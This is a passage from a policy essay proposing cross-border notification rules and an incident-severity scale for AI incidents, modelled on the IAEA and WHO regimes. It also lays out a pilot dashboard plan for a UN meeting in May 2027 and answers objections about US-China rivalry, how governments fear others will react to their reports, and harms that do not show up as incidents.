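The nuclear rules date from 1986, when the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within months, states adopted a convention on early notification under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If an accident may release radioactive material that could affect another country's safety, the responsible state must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where.

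| | WHO regulations | IAEA convention | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notifies | The state where the event happens | The state with jurisdiction or control over the activity | The developer's home state, once the developer has told it |
| What triggers it | Two of four answers, or a listed disease | A release that may affect another country | A test for harm or loss of control across borders |
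| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | Immediately | Hours for a warning, days for a fuller record |
| Unofficial reports | The WHO can ask the state to verify them | The convention sets no procedure | An office with the right to ask |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | Probably none at first |

The IAEA's approach to responsibility suits AI better than the WHO's. The Medicare breach affected Australia, but OpenAI, a US company, held the logs. A rule based only on where the event happened would have required Australia to report something it did not know about. Basing the rule on jurisdiction would have made the United States responsible for reporting, but only after OpenAI had told the US government. Any treaty would therefore need a national law that requires developers to report incidents.

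The WHO's four questions adapt well to AI incidents. In this illustration, "spread" means effects in another country, and the last question is whether other governments might restrict the AI system.

| Event | Serious? | Unusual? | Affects another country? | Likely restrictions? | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Medicare breach | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
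| Costa Mesa officer tracking a woman | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Gang using cloned voices to rob people abroad (invented) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The test picks out the two intrusions without anyone having to decide how serious they were. It is flawed because the voice-cloning case also passes, and there may be thousands of similar cases. Governments could report common crimes as quarterly totals and issue individual notices only for new kinds of event.

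The other nuclear precedent is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. States rate their own events and can revise the rating. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised the rating to 5 and finally to 7.

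INES, the international scale for nuclear events, has separate criteria for harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a facility, and the failure of safety measures even when nobody gets hurt. A scale for AI incidents could do the same. The Hugging Face breach would then score low for injury and high for failed safeguards, which would describe it better than a single label.

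The levels of an AI scale would be harder to define. Nuclear experts can measure a radioactive release, but there is no common unit for a stolen password, a wrongful arrest and a suicide. An AI scale could begin with three or four levels and worked examples, and leave out any claim that one level is ten times worse than another.

AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks mainly in how hard they are for other countries to detect. Sweden could measure radiation from Chernobyl, and a foreign hospital can test a sick traveller, but an intrusion by an AI agent may leave traces only on a server that nobody examines. Other countries would often be unable to tell whether a government that reported no incidents was being honest, so verification would have to include access to developers' logs.

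### A plan for May 2027

The dashboard described earlier does not exist, and a full one could not be ready by May. A small team could prepare a pilot by hand, with perhaps 20 well-checked incidents and a short capacity page for each country that volunteers. The UN has not announced a deadline for written submissions, but it would fall around 25 February if the UN left the same gap before the meeting as in 2026.

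| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Data cut-off |
| 1–19 February | Companies and governments check their entries and reply |
| 25 February | The team freezes the data and sends them to the UN as a written submission |
| March | Organisers and governments use them to choose questions |
| 5 April | The team publishes a two-page briefing note |
| 26 April | The team adds a one-page list of major changes, without new totals |
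| 3–4 May | Delegates meet in New York |
| June | The team sends unanswered questions to the consultations before the September review |
| May 2028 | The team repeats the same measurements |

The data would be three months old when delegates met. This delay is reasonable because it would give governments time to check the data, and the late list would cover any major developments in the meantime.

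The briefing note should have one figure and one question for each cluster. If the 2027 co-chairs keep the Geneva clusters, it might look like this:

| Cluster | Figure | Question for delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Public services that publish how many decisions AI makes | Which service should publish this first? |
| AI divides | Countries with a staffed contact for AI incidents and a legal power to demand logs | Who could share investigators with a country that has none? |
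| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Days between a developer detecting an incident and telling those affected | How long is too long when the victim is abroad? |
| Human rights | Share of records that state who suffered harm | Where can those people complain, and in which languages? |

For the safety question, the note could use the Medicare breach, in which this gap was at least 29 days. A delegate can state that figure in ten seconds, and it leads naturally to a proposal for a deadline. A worldwide total of AI incidents would be just as quick to state but wouldn't lead to any particular proposal.

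She could then add one fact about her own country. For example, if it has no office that a foreign developer could call at night, she could say so and ask whether a neighbouring country would take the calls. Admitting this would help other small states more than another statement in favour of trustworthy AI.

A year later, the team should repeat the original test and again publish how many governments list a contact and how many answer a test message within an hour. Suppose 45 governments list a contact in May 2027 and 30 of them answer in time. If 80 list a contact the next year but only 32 answer in time, the number that can be reached quickly has barely grown. The team should also follow up any offers of help that countries made in New York.

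### Objections

Rivalry between the United States and China could prevent any of this from happening. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a working-level official to Geneva, while China has been building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish. Participants in their July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific issues.

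A dashboard built from public sources needs no government's permission, and sharing information is much easier for governments than accepting controls. FES Geneva's *Global dialogue on AI governance* describes a study that listed incident reporting among the areas where the efforts of the United States, China, the EU and five other countries converge. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, during the Cold War.

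But two countries can both require incident reports at home and still refuse to share them with each other. The Soviet Union also signed after a disaster that everyone could measure. A narrow arrangement seems more realistic than a general one. It could sensibly start with incidents involving open models, an example the July participants gave. Developers in both countries release such models, and neither government can recall them once people have downloaded them.

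The dashboard could also make the rivalry worse. If it relied on English-language news, it would show many incidents at US companies and few at Chinese ones. American officials could reasonably call these counts biased, and Chinese officials might quote them anyway. The list of searched languages on each country's page would help in responding to both groups.

Governments also fear how others will react to their reports. In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that reports that AI in its hospitals has harmed patients might similarly expect investors to pull out.

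Leaving rankings out of the dashboards would help a little. The IAEA's guidance on INES advises against using the scale to compare countries' safety, partly because countries report minor events differently. Capacity rankings can also mislead. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom first and second for preparedness, and both then suffered very high death tolls from Covid-19.

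A newspaper could still download the data and publish its own ranking of countries, so governments would need a reason to report, such as quick access to investigators from another country. The WHO offers help when a state notifies it of an outbreak. Without a similar offer in an AI scheme, poorer countries would take a risk by reporting and get very little in return.

Some harms don't occur as incidents that a database can record. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, told the Geneva session that the most widespread harm from AI was "ambient doubt" about what is real. Politicians can dismiss genuine footage as fake, and no database entry captures the general loss of trust. Latvia's delegate described another slow problem, that AI models work less well and cost several times more to use in small languages.

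This objection is hard to answer with a dashboard alone. Surveys and language tests can measure some of these harms, and the page could link to them. But co-chairs who chose their questions only from the incident data would favour crashes and break-ins over problems that build up gradually. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers culture, democracy and personal autonomy as well as security, so it is a better guide to the whole agenda. It also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, which is a reason not to make every decision wait for a count.

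Finally, the data may not change anyone's position. Pakistan's delegate argued in Geneva that a few states and companies set the standards for safe AI, and more incident records will not settle who should set them. Experts wrote the Panel's brief, which included a famous case and had an audience of world leaders, but it led to no known decision.

Governments seem to respond more to evidence about their own incidents, as the White House did with the visa applications and Australia did with the Medicare breach. This suggests that country pages would influence delegates more than global charts would. In New York, a dashboard is unlikely to persuade the United States to accept international controls, but it might help 20 governments discover that they have no contact person for AI incidents.
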